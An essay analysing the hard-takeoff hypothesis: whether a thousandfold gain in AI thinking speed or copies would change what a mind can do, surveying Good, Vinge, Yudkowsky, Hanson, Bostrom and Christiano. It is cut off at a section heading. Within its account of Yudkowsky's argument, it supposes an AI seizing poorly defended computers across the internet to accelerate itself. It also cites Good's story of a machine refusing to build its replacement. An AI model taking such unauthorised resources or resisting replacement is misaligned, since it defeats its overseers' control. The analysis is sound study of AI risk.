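# Hard takeoff: would a thousandfold gain in throughput quickly change what a mind can do?

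## What the claim says and what its terms mean

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) rises from roughly human ability to far beyond it within minutes, days or months. People who expect one usually attribute it to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps build a better version of itself or a successor, which then does the same. A soft takeoff is the same rise spread over years or decades. The difference matters mostly because a soft takeoff would let governments and engineers watch weaker systems go wrong and adjust, whereas they may get only one attempt in a hard takeoff.

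One claim inside this idea concerns sheer quantity of thought. It has three steps:

1. A self-improving mind could quickly come to do a thousand times as much thinking per day as before.
2. That much extra thinking would change what the mind can do, beyond making it finish sooner.
3. Human psychological arrangements would not survive the change. These are the traits, motives, memory limits, sense of self and social ties that together make a human mind work as it does.

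Someone can accept one step of the claim without accepting the others. They might grant the thousandfold gain and still expect the mind to be like an ordinary clever person who works much faster. A mind might also gain no new kind of ability and still break down, because a thousand years of solitary work in one calendar year would strain anybody. "Quickly" applies only to the gain. A mind that took thirty years to become a thousand times faster would be just as fast at the end, but hardly anyone would call that a hard takeoff.

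The psychological step also assumes that the mind starts out humanlike. It applies most directly to an emulation, a detailed computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. An AI that never had human motives or memory has no such arrangement to lose, unless its training or builders gave it something similar.

### Ways to do more thinking

Throughput is the amount of thinking a system does per unit of outside time. Suppose that *N* copies of a mind run at once, each at *s* times human speed, and that one second of human-equivalent thought costs *c* computer operations. If the hardware performs *C* operations per second, the most throughput it can deliver, counted in human-equivalents, is

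*N* × *s* = *C* / *c*

Buying computers raises *C*. Better algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a given level of ability takes less computation, lowers *c*. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings of the right-hand side (2¹⁰ is 1,024) and can come from any mixture of the two, such as a hundred times the hardware and ten times the efficiency.

Serial speed is the number of steps of thought, each depending on the last, that a single mind completes per unit of outside time. Adding a second rack of machines does not make any one step shorter. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, points out that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying hardware. But the owner could most easily use that hardware to run more copies of the mind.

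Fast parts don't guarantee a fast mind either. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), an early book-length treatment of how to build a benevolent self-improving AI, gives figures for a one-kilogram mechanical nanocomputer, a paper design by the engineer Eric Drexler. Its clock would run about a million times faster than a neuron can fire. It would perform 10²¹ operations per second, against an upper-bound estimate of 10¹⁷ for a human brain, so *C* / *c* is ten thousand. The machine could run one brain-sized mind at up to ten thousand times human speed, not a million times. It could instead run ten such minds at a thousand times human speed, or ten thousand at human speed.

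The British statistician I. J. Good saw this gap in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He expected computers to reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times the brain's, but noted that the human cortex has roughly five billion neurons all working in parallel. He concluded that a machine cleverer than people would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too. He wasn't certain, because he didn't know the value of *c* in the notation above. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain may spend much of its activity on redundancy, and a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations.

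### What a factor of a thousand means

At a higher serial speed, the outside time needed for a stretch of thinking is the time it would take at human speed divided by the speedup. The table shows this outside time for three speeds.

| Thinking at human speed | 1,000 times | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a ten-hour book | 36 seconds | 3.6 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| An eight-hour working day | 29 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
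| A four-year doctorate | 35 hours | 3.5 hours | 2 minutes |
| One year | under 9 hours | 53 minutes | 32 seconds |
| A thousand years | 1 year | 37 days | under 9 hours |

Bostrom's well-known examples use the two larger factors. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage in which an emulation at ten thousand times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one at a million times human speed does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. Those figures are correct, but his falling teacup example is less accurate. Bostrom imagines a mind at ten thousand times human speed watching a friend's dropped teacup fall "over the course of several hours". A cup that falls one metre lands in 0.45 seconds, which such a mind would experience as 75 minutes. For the fall to seem to last three hours, the cup would have to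 drop nearly six metres. At a thousand times human speed, which is the speed in the claim, the one-metre fall would seem to last seven and a half minutes.

To the fast mind, outside events seem a thousand times slower. A friend's one-second pause before answering feels like 17 minutes, a day feels like 2.7 years, and the four weeks a cell culture needs to grow feel like 77 years.

### Why a thousand copies are not one fast mind

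A thousand people working for a day and one person working a thousand times as fast for a day have the same throughput, but they can't always get the same things done. Suppose there are forty problems, each of which takes a day's thought at normal speed and depends on the answer to the one before. The fast person finishes in 58 minutes, while the thousand people need forty days because only one of them can do useful work at a time.

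Most jobs fall somewhere between a pure chain and a pure heap. If a fraction *p* of the work divides evenly among *N* workers and the rest has to run in sequence, the job as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. With a thousand copies and 90 percent of the work divisible, the job goes 9.9 times faster. With 99 percent divisible it goes 91 times faster, and with 99.9 percent still only 500. The one fast mind gets the full thousand in every case, at least for the part of the job that consists of thinking.

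Computer networks have a close parallel. Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary distinguishes latency, the delay before a message arrives, from bandwidth, the amount that can travel at once. Adding a second identical channel doubles the bandwidth but doesn't change the latency. Similarly, adding copies of a mind increases bandwidth, but only greater serial speed shortens the delay before an answer.

*Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately find it only a bit sooner than one would, depending on how much their luck and skill vary. Groups also need time to communicate. It suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything. It considers the objection that groups bring diverse knowledge and approaches, and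 replies that one fast mind could take up varied approaches at different times. The objection is weak anyway for copies of a single mind, since they start with the same knowledge and blind spots.

I think that reply is right for an idealised thinker and much less safe for a human one.

To do the work of a thousand colleagues, the fast mind has to do their tasks one after another. After one calendar year it has a thousand years of memories, while each of the thousand copies has one. The fast mind can use what it learns from one task in the next, but the copies may each have to learn the same lesson separately unless their designers find a way to share memories between them. In a human psychology, speed strains memory and companionship, while copying strains the sense of being one particular person.

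Distance may limit how much hardware can serve a single fast mind. Yudkowsky's glossary reports a conjecture, built on a measure by Anders Sandberg, that a mind may feel unified only if a signal can cross it within about one tick of its clock. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain's tick lasts about five milliseconds. At a thousand times the speed, a tick lasts five microseconds, in which light travels 1.5 kilometres. If the conjecture holds, a mind running at that speed could fill a large building, but machines scattered across a continent would run many separate minds rather than a single fast one.

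### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom sorts superintelligence into three forms, which overlap only partly with the ways of gaining throughput. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, though it may not be faster at the tasks humans can do. Bostrom compares its advantage over humans to the advantage humans have over other animals.

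Serial speed gives the first of Bostrom's forms, speed superintelligence, and copies give the second, collective superintelligence, though the number of copies doesn't measure how well they are organised. Efficiency is not on his list because it is a way to get more speed or more copies. Quality, his third form, is not a kind of throughput, so the second step of the claim amounts to saying that enough throughput turns into quality.

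Bostrom does offer a route from greater speed to new abilities. In *Superintelligence 5*'s summary, the three forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at as it stands, but share the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually build the others. A fast mind with a thousand years to work could do the research that produces a better mind. This thesis is weaker than it may look, because the new ability belongs to a successor or a rebuilt version of the original. A person can accept it and still deny that extra hours alone ever let a mind do what was previously beyond it.

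The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge raised this doubt in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He distinguished weak superhumanity, roughly a human mind run faster, from strong superhumanity, and asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight. Yudkowsky draws the same distinction in his glossary, where weak superintelligence is human thought at enormously higher speeds and strong superintelligence involves a difference like that between a human and a chimpanzee.

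The same glossary entry also records a purely numerical suggestion, though Yudkowsky could not recall who made it. On that scale, a "transhuman" mind has three or four times human computing or cognitive capacity, and a "superintelligence" has a hundred or a thousand times. A thousandfold gain would therefore produce a superintelligence by definition, but whether the resulting mind would differ from a person as a person differs from a chimpanzee is a question of fact. That question is easy to miss when the same word is used for both the numerical gain and the difference in ability.

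### From Good to *Creating Friendly AI*

The idea is older than the terms for it. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) traces it to Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines probably "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and to a 1959 paper in which Good described the mechanism he later named.

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same in turn, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The argument establishes that the first such machine would be a better designer than its makers, but not that each round of design would be easier than the last,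 and it gives no dates or durations for the explosion. Good also considered a science-fiction story about a machine that refuses to build its replacement for fear of losing its job. He answered that the machine could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment, though gradual improvement seems at odds with a hard takeoff.

In a less famous remark, Good granted that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a waste of money, but thought it "fairly probable" that at double the cost the machine could be ultraintelligent. This is a bolder claim about ability than the claim that a thousandfold gain would change what a mind can do, and he gave no derivation for it. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

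Discussion of takeoffs took shape on the mailing list of the Extropians, a loose group of technological optimists. In September 1998, its members spent two weeks arguing over Vinge's idea of a singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and older models of the future stop working. Vinge divided the possible futures into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff, but gave no timescales. He also repeated that emulations with a faster clock would be superhuman only in the weak sense, meaning they would impress outsiders but not be much greater within themselves.

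Yudkowsky, in a message to the list that month, contrasted two feedback loops. Human intelligence enhancement would have "a relatively long takeoff time", since enhanced people must first invent better technology, which must then be used to enhance people. A pure AI's loop would have only one stage. Another message, *Whose fault are the infinities?* (1999), restates a numerical example he had published in 1996. If computing speed doubles every two years, and AIs running on those computers take over the research, the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and so on. Those intervals add up to four years, by which point the formula gives infinite speed. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, would take all but about a day and a half of the four years, and the tenth alone would take about a day and a half. Yudkowsky meant the series to illustrate feedback and did not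 consider it a plausible forecast. The series covers only speed, so it bears on how quickly the gain might come but not on what a mind could do with it.

*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) defines a hard takeoff as a scenario in which a mind goes from prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence to "strong transhumanity or superintelligence over the course of days or hours". AIs near the human level would then exist very briefly, if at all. The glossary counts faster human thought as weak superintelligence, so a mind that became enormously faster in an afternoon, but no deeper, would seem to have undergone a hard takeoff.

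### How fast counts as fast

Later writers used the same terms with different thresholds. The LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* defines a hard takeoff as one that takes minutes, days or months, and a soft takeoff as one that takes years or decades. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He measures from when a system is roughly human-level to when it far exceeds the combined intellect of present-day humanity, a much higher threshold than outdoing any one person. A six-month takeoff is therefore hard by the wiki's definition, moderate by Bostrom's, and too slow to count as hard by Yudkowsky's 2001 definition.

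Timing a takeoff requires a starting point, and there may not be a clear one. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of the competing usages, includes the researcher Tobias Baumann's objection that AI will probably pass people in some domains well before others, so no single moment marks "human-level". Baumann would instead track the share of economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems. The survey also shows that "hard takeoff", or "Foom", often implies both speed and one system getting far ahead of everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson rejected the idea of one system getting so far ahead, but he expected an economy of emulations that could double in months, so he and Yudkowsky disagreed about more than speed.

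Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy rather than the abilities of any particular mind. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. A takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than recent growth. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, while at the roughly 3 percent typical of recent decades, doubling takes over twenty years.

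The two kinds of measure can give different results for the same history. Suppose AI systems weaker than people double world output over four years. One laboratory's system then goes from human-level to vastly superhuman in a week, and output doubles again within a year. This is a fast takeoff by Bostrom's measure but a slow one by Christiano's, because output doubled over four years before it doubled in one. People who argue about "takeoff speed" without saying which measure they mean can therefore disagree about this case and both be right.

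A third approach is to check whether progress departs from its past trend. The researcher Katja Grace calls an advance discontinuous when it raises some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would have led people to expect, and she measures the jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. A continuous takeoff stays roughly on the extrapolated line, but it can still be fast. Suppose an AI system's throughput has doubled every month for years and continues to do so. Ten months before it matches one human worker, it does about a thousandth of that worker's thinking, and ten months after, it does about a thousand times as much. Throughput has stayed on trend, so the jump is worth zero years on Grace's measure, despite the thousandfold rise in ten months. Whether this also counts as a takeoff defined by elapsed time depends on whether a thousandfold throughput amounts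 to superhuman ability.

Trend lines also depend on what the observer plots. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents the history of British GDP as a smooth exponential in which the Industrial Revolution is hard to pick out, even though it transformed the country. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* instead emphasizes that technological progress was much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so someone in 1800 who extrapolated from the previous hundred years would have badly mispredicted the next hundred.

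## The case for a sudden jump in ability

Yudkowsky made the best-known modern argument for a hard takeoff in late 2008, in an online debate with Hanson about whether generally intelligent AIs could rapidly improve their own abilities, and he revised it in 2013. The argument depends partly on faster thinking but more on feedback. A self-improving AI could put most of its gains in thinking back into the process that produced them, which neither evolution nor human research could do, although both produced better ways of thinking.

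### Reinvested returns

Yudkowsky starts from the difference between spending the interest on an investment and reinvesting it. A bondholder who spends the interest receives the same amount every year, so the total received after *t* years is *y* = *mt*. A bondholder who buys more bonds with the interest earns interest on a growing sum, so

d*y*/d*t* = *my*

and the investment grows exponentially. At 7 percent a year, a century of spent interest adds up to seven times the original stake. A century of continuous reinvestment multiplies the stake by nearly 1,100.

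In Yudkowsky's view, minds have so far improved without this kind of reinvestment. Natural selection improved hominid brains without becoming any more effective itself. People then built up knowledge at a roughly exponential rate, but could not use it to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years, likewise describes the work of engineers whose brains run at a constant speed. He thought it would be very odd if the curve kept its shape once the improving computers were doing the engineering.

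He expected such a loop either to die out, because each improvement yielded too little further improvement, or to accelerate out of control as the improvements built on one another. Growth would stay at a pace people could follow only if returns diminished at just the right rate through every change of hardware and design. He called this the soft takeoff "keyhole" and thought an AI was unlikely to pass through it. He accepted that a designer might use up the easy gains first, but saw no reason for them to run out at or below the human level.

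### Hardware that is already there

The self-improvement loop might also speed up suddenly if the AI acquired more hardware from outside. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that the changes it already has in mind would take fifty years. It then gets vastly more hardware to run the same algorithms, either by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet or by renting a much bigger cloud service.

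How much extra computing power helps depends on the algorithms. A chess program that searches move by move needs exponentially more computing power for linear gains in playing strength, while human players seem to gain rank roughly in proportion to the time they spend studying. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI might fall between the two, so that 10,000 times the computing power would give only 10 times the rate of improvement. He thought that was enough, because the fifty-year programme would take five years even if nothing else changed, and every later improvement to the code would have a larger effect by running on 10,000 times as much hardware.

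The guess implies quite poor returns on throughput. If the relationship is a power law, the rate of improvement rises as the fourth root of computing power, so a thousandfold gain makes improvement 5.6 times faster and shortens the fifty-year programme to about nine years. A hard takeoff would have to be faster than nine years, or even five, so the rest of the acceleration has to come from feedback.

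Yudkowsky also believed there was a hardware overhang, meaning computing power that exists before anyone knows how to use it for high-grade thinking. A 2008 processor ran at about two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. Under neuroscientists' "hundred-step rule", which is based on this firing rate, anything a person does in about a second can involve at most a hundred sequential steps of brain activity. Yudkowsky suspected that the brain uses much of its enormous parallelism to look up stored answers, to make up for this slowness. If so, a medium-sized computer cluster with less total computing power than a brain might still think much faster than a person, once somebody wrote the right program.

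He suspected this but offered no measurement to support it. Today's large neural networks run on chips millions of times faster than neurons and still need massive parallelism, which is some evidence against the idea that parallelism mainly compensates for slow parts.

### When an AI can do AI theory

A program can make small changes to its own code without understanding why its design works. Yudkowsky expected the major jump in ability to come when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject. It would then improve the ideas behind its design as well as the details. He guessed that an AI would gain this ability at about the time it could do everything else humans can, though he admitted he was relying mostly on intuition.

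Yudkowsky (2013) later argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that an intelligence explosion could begin with an AI far weaker than Good's ultraintelligent machine. Natural selection can't do computer science at all, but it produced human intelligence by trying an enormous number of organisms. An AI with more insight than natural selection but less than a human researcher might succeed by making many mediocre improvements and using each one immediately. At the upper end, he considers an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann that works faster and on more things at once than any human designer. He argues that if this AI couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't build it either. His median estimate for the starting point lies between the two, and he says it rests mostly on ignorance.

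### The uranium pile

In 2008 Yudkowsky compared extra hardware to extra uranium. A pile of uranium follows the same physics whatever its size, but in a bigger pile each neutron has more chances to split an atom before it escapes, so adding uranium can start a chain reaction. In a 2013 paper he asked more generally how much additional thinking power an AI gets by using the thinking power it has to build bigger, faster or better-designed minds. He called this gain the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

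The key number for a pile is *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. Suppose, similarly, that each improvement to an AI leads to *k* further improvements of the same size. If *k* is below 1, the first improvement eventually produces a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

If each improvement leads to another *k* times as large, the total gain is twice the first improvement when *k* is 0.5 and ten times when *k* is 0.9. When *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. A process below that threshold can still produce a large gain. At *k* = 0.999, the total reaches a thousand times the first improvement before progress stops.

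Enrico Fermi's team produced the first man-made chain reaction of this kind in Chicago in December 1942. They slowly withdrew a rod that absorbed neutrons, and after each withdrawal the neutron count rose and levelled off. At *k* = 1.0006 the count kept rising, doubling every two minutes until they shut the pile down 28 minutes later. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

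So *k* determines whether the reaction sustains itself, and the delay between one round and the next has an enormous effect on its speed. For AI, that delay is the generation time, the time the process needs to go once around its loop. Yudkowsky accordingly sets out three possibilities:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** An AI that puts in an amount of work *w* gets back only the logarithm of *w*. From 1,000 units of work it gets 6.9, and reinvesting those 6.9 raises the next return by about a tenth of one percent.
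- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AIs gradually take over the world's intellectual work and economic growth speeds up, but no single AI contributes more than a sliver of the total. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Explosion (*k* well above 1, with short delays).** One AI rewrites its software or acquires existing hardware, and reinvests the gains without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

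Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, and allows that the period before superintelligence might last years or seconds. He says he isn't arguing by analogy with Fermi's nuclear pile, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance that his pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers. Nobody could do the equivalent calculation for an AI, and Yudkowsky sees very little way to quantify the chance that extra hardware alone would push one over the threshold.

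### What the size of the brain shows

Yudkowsky's main evidence against a fizzle is that human intelligence evolved at all. Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, but he thinks most of the difference in ability probably comes from how the brain works. Evolution can change the size of an organ fairly quickly, so *Australopithecus* would have evolved into modern humans much sooner if size were all it took. Still, the improved design didn't need a hundred times as much brain, as it might have if every step up in ability took exponentially more hardware.

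Yudkowsky extends this slightly with an argument from economics. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking on 19 percent, and extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favor using less energy and brains would shrink. Hominid brains grew instead, so the better designs must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

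The same history doesn't suggest that progress was getting harder. By his dates, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from there to modern humans. He grants that selection for intelligence probably intensified, so the shorter second interval doesn't show that improvement became easier.

All this evidence covers only a fourfold increase, which is two doublings, while a thousandfold increase is about ten. It also measures reproductive success, which can differ from insight. If the slightly cleverer of two rivals wins every mate, a tiny gain in ability produces a large gain in offspring. Comparisons among living people add little. Brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3, childhood nutrition may explain part of that correlation, and some people have brains 25 percent larger than average without being superintelligent.

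A more serious problem is that the gap between humans and chimpanzees may come largely from a change that can happen only once, when people began to talk and write and each generation could start with what earlier ones had learned. If most human achievement depends on that change, another fourfold increase in brain size might bring nothing comparable. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only 1 percent of the way through it, because they can't copy a skill from one head to another as AIs could. He also gives the counter-argument that going from no sharing to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot. He acknowledges that growth records can't show which view is right. The human-chimpanzee gap is his best example of a difference in kind, so this uncertainty makes it much harder to predict whether another such difference lies ahead.

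### One large mind or many small ones

Yudkowsky was more interested in making a mind bigger than in copying it or speeding it up. A bigger mind would need more computation for each second of thought, so it might not increase throughput measured in human-equivalents, but he thought it would be worth much more.

He points out that four chimpanzees together have about as much brain as one human but cannot match a human's abilities. He says that sixty squirrels likewise cannot match a chimpanzee, and that a manager would be foolish to replace a programmer who has ten years' experience with ten who have one year each. A thousand scientists might between them have read every paper in a field, but they have to share what they know through speech and writing. One scientist who had read everything could notice directly that a result in one paper explains a puzzle in another.

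The 2013 paper adds that splitting one processor into ten parts that communicate slowly can never improve its performance and will make it much worse on many problems. Yudkowsky suspects that ten times as many researchers with brains a fifth the size would do no better at most intellectual work, even though total brain volume would double. Overall, he ranks better-designed minds first, larger or faster minds second, and extra minds last.

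Yudkowsky also cites a 1999 chess match in which the champion Garry Kasparov played "the World", a team of over fifty thousand people that chose its moves by vote. About five thousand people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, with perhaps a five-thousandth of his opponents' combined brain tissue. But Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum during the game, and added a note saying this substantially weakened the evidence. The team also played far better than its strongest individual members, so having more people did help.

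None of these examples separates size from design. A human brain is both larger and better designed than a chimpanzee's, and nobody has compared a hundred people with a single brain fifty times the normal size. Yudkowsky joked that if groups were better, evolution would have given humans four chimpanzee heads that argued with one another. The joke is weak evidence, because evolution works by small useful steps and no such path leads to four heads. Comparing AI copies to human committees also underestimates the copies. If they can transfer what they learn directly, as he expects, they avoid much of the waste that makes a thousand scientists far less than a thousand times as productive as one.

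### Time as "serial causal depth"

On speed, Yudkowsky argues that the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mostly because of time, meaning the chance for events to happen one after another, which he calls "serial causal depth". Nobody could invent the transistor until somebody had discovered electricity. The chip-maker Intel could have afforded twice as many researchers, but it evidently didn't expect them to deliver the next generation of chips in half the time.

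Computers can perform a great many steps one after another. If people had talked in a single conversation without a break for the past 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion remarks. A 2013 processor performs a hundred times that many steps in a day, though each step is far simpler than a remark.

This looks like a strong argument that a thousandfold speedup would matter, at least where discoveries need only thought. But in the same discussion Yudkowsky backs away from the view behind his 1996 example, in which ever-faster computers did the research. By 2013 he no longer thought it very probable that gains in hardware speed would be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion.

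One reason was that the speed at which a processor carries out successive steps had barely risen since 2004. Better algorithms also looked more valuable to him than faster hardware, and he noted that the dominant species on Earth isn't the one with the fastest neurons. New chips also take too long to arrive. A rational AI would prefer a return of 0.1 percent an hour to a hundredfold return after a year, because the hourly gains, if reinvested, would compound to more than six-thousandfold in that time. He still expected very fast thinking to appear at some stage, partly because better algorithms would need fewer steps per thought.

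Yudkowsky says outright that sped-up humans would not be superintelligences. He expects a difference in kind to come from better-designed minds, and perhaps larger ones. His argument therefore strongly supports the idea that a self-improving AI could quickly gain throughput, but gives little support to the idea that throughput alone would change what a mind can do.

He also considers whether a fast mind would spend most of its time waiting for the outside world. Astronomers who thought twice as fast might still be held up by limited telescope time. But most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that people hold up the work more than equipment does. He imagines a high-speed civilisation in a box with a slow internet connection, doing everything it can to get faster tools. How long that would take depends on what it could work out from existing data, and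 he names predicting protein shapes as one promising route.

### Is the keyhole really so narrow?

The choice between fizzling and running away may come from the equation people use. A common way to write the feedback loop is

d*A*/d*t* = *mA*^*r*

where *A* is the AI's capability and *r* is the growth exponent. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1 it falls behind an exponential, and above 1 it reaches infinity at a finite date. Steady exponential growth then seems to need a miraculous coincidence, because *r* could be anything and only one value will do.

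*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of self-improvement, points out that this result depends mostly on the assumed form of the equation. If capability *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A* log *A*, for instance, it outpaces every exponential but never becomes infinite at any finite date.

The keyhole is also much wider over a limited range, even if the power law is right. Suppose capability starts at 1 and initially grows at 100 percent a year, compounded continuously. The table shows how long capability takes to rise a thousandfold.

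| Growth exponent *r* | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time for the last tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61 years | 43 years |
| 0.9 | 10 years | 4.1 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.1 | 5 years | 1.3 years |
| 1.5 | 1.9 years | 50 days |

Growth technically fizzles with an exponent of 0.9 and explodes with an exponent of 1.1, but the thousandfold gain takes ten years in the first case and five in the second. The difference becomes extreme only later, at the ten-year mark, when the first curve has just passed a thousandfold and the second has gone to infinity. An argument about where growth ends up if it continues forever is therefore little use for predicting a rise of ten doublings, which is about a thousandfold.

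Each round of self-improvement takes time, because somebody or something has to design a change, make it and test it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if the time per round has a minimum above zero, capability can't reach infinity at a finite date, however large the gain from each round. If each round adds a fixed percentage, growth settles into an ordinary exponential. A plausible course, according to the paper, is exponential growth at the pace of human research, then acceleration as AIs take over the work, then faster exponential growth at machine speed until progress levels off.

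This refutes the claim that a self-improving AI must either stall or run away, but it doesn't show that the takeoff would be soft. If each round of improvement adds 10 percent, a thousandfold gain takes 73 rounds. That is about 18 years if a round takes three months, or ten weeks if it takes a day. Growth is smooth and exponential in both cases, but only the slower one gives people time to adjust.

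Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the timescales on which people can react are a small part of all possible timescales, just as liveable temperatures are a small part of the temperatures found in the universe, so an AI will probably be much too slow or much too fast to fall within that range. But an AI project doesn't start at a random speed. At first people do the research, build the chips and run the experiments, so progress begins at a human pace and has to speed up from there. Estimating how quickly it does so takes the formal growth models and data.

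### Can a mind made of learned weights rewrite itself?

In Yudkowsky's 2008 account, an AI rewrites its own source code. But a neural network's code is fairly short, and most of its ability lies in learned weights, the huge set of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody designed those numbers one by one or can read them like a blueprint. One of Yudkowsky's readers predicted at the time that a working AI would have a small program and a vast number of learned coefficients. The reader added that the program would leave little to optimise, and that the network's complexity might grow faster than its ability to understand itself.

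The prediction about weights was right, but an AI doesn't need to understand its own weights to build something better. Yudkowsky counts writing an entirely new AI as self-improvement, and even earning money to buy more server time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several loops that suit neural networks. An AI might make its successor's training more efficient, find ways to fine-tune its own weights, or improve its harness, the software that gives it tools and organises its work.

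The objection is stronger as a point about speed. Rewriting a program might take minutes, whereas the 2026 paper estimates that each round of designing better pretraining, the main stage of a model's training, takes months. Changing the harness, the software around the model, can take seconds, but the paper expects those gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Self-improvement in a mind made of weights may therefore sustain itself but go only as fast as the slow part of each round allows, much as delayed neutrons limited the speed of the chain reaction in Fermi's pile.

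Learned weights also weaken one of Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking AIs would be easier to improve than people. In 2013 he described the brain as "undocumented spaghetti code" that is very hard to read, let alone edit. Learned weights are undocumented too, although a computer can copy or alter them instantly, which is an advantage over neurons.

### The case in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that AI systems are now "grown not crafted", in the words of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 podcast interview *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)*. They use this fact mainly to argue that such systems are hard to predict and control.

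They still argue that machines could think much faster than people. On the book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* compares transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire at most about a hundred times. Even if imitating one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a human:

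1,000,000,000 / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

This claim is only about the serial speed that current technology physically permits. It leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that took many more than a thousand steps in sequence. It also leaves out how much hardware such a mind would need. At a few hundred transistors for each of a hundred billion neurons, just representing which ones are firing would take tens of trillions of transistors.

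Proponents of a sudden jump now rely more on thresholds than on equations. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that feedback loops often cause threshold effects, and that any of a dozen factors might be the "missing piece" that lets one laboratory's AI pull away as humans pulled away from other animals. This argument keeps the 2008 comparison with human evolution and the uncertainty about how much of the human advantage was a one-time gain.

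But they no longer rest their conclusion on a fast takeoff. *Contra Collier on IABIED* responds to a critic, Collier, who complained that the book gives the intelligence explosion two sentences in its introduction and never justifies it, even though everything afterwards depends on it. Collier added that neural networks have improved continuously, through steady gains in algorithms and computing power. The book's companion site says the argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, because superintelligence would be just as deadly after a slow one, and that the possibility of a fast takeoff is a reason to act soon. That may answer Collier's complaint, but it adds no evidence for a sudden jump.

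## The case for slow or limited gains

People often confuse two kinds of doubt about a hard takeoff. Hanson accepts that machine intelligence could make growth far faster than it is now, but he doesn't believe that one system could far outpace everyone else by redesigning itself. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the growth itself, and thinks nobody has given good reason to expect machine intelligence to keep accelerating until it is hundreds or thousands of times beyond the human level.

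*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the pair's 2008 posts and several later ones. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the book, Hanson thought there was less than a 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky put the chance above 10 percent.

### Thousands of small insights

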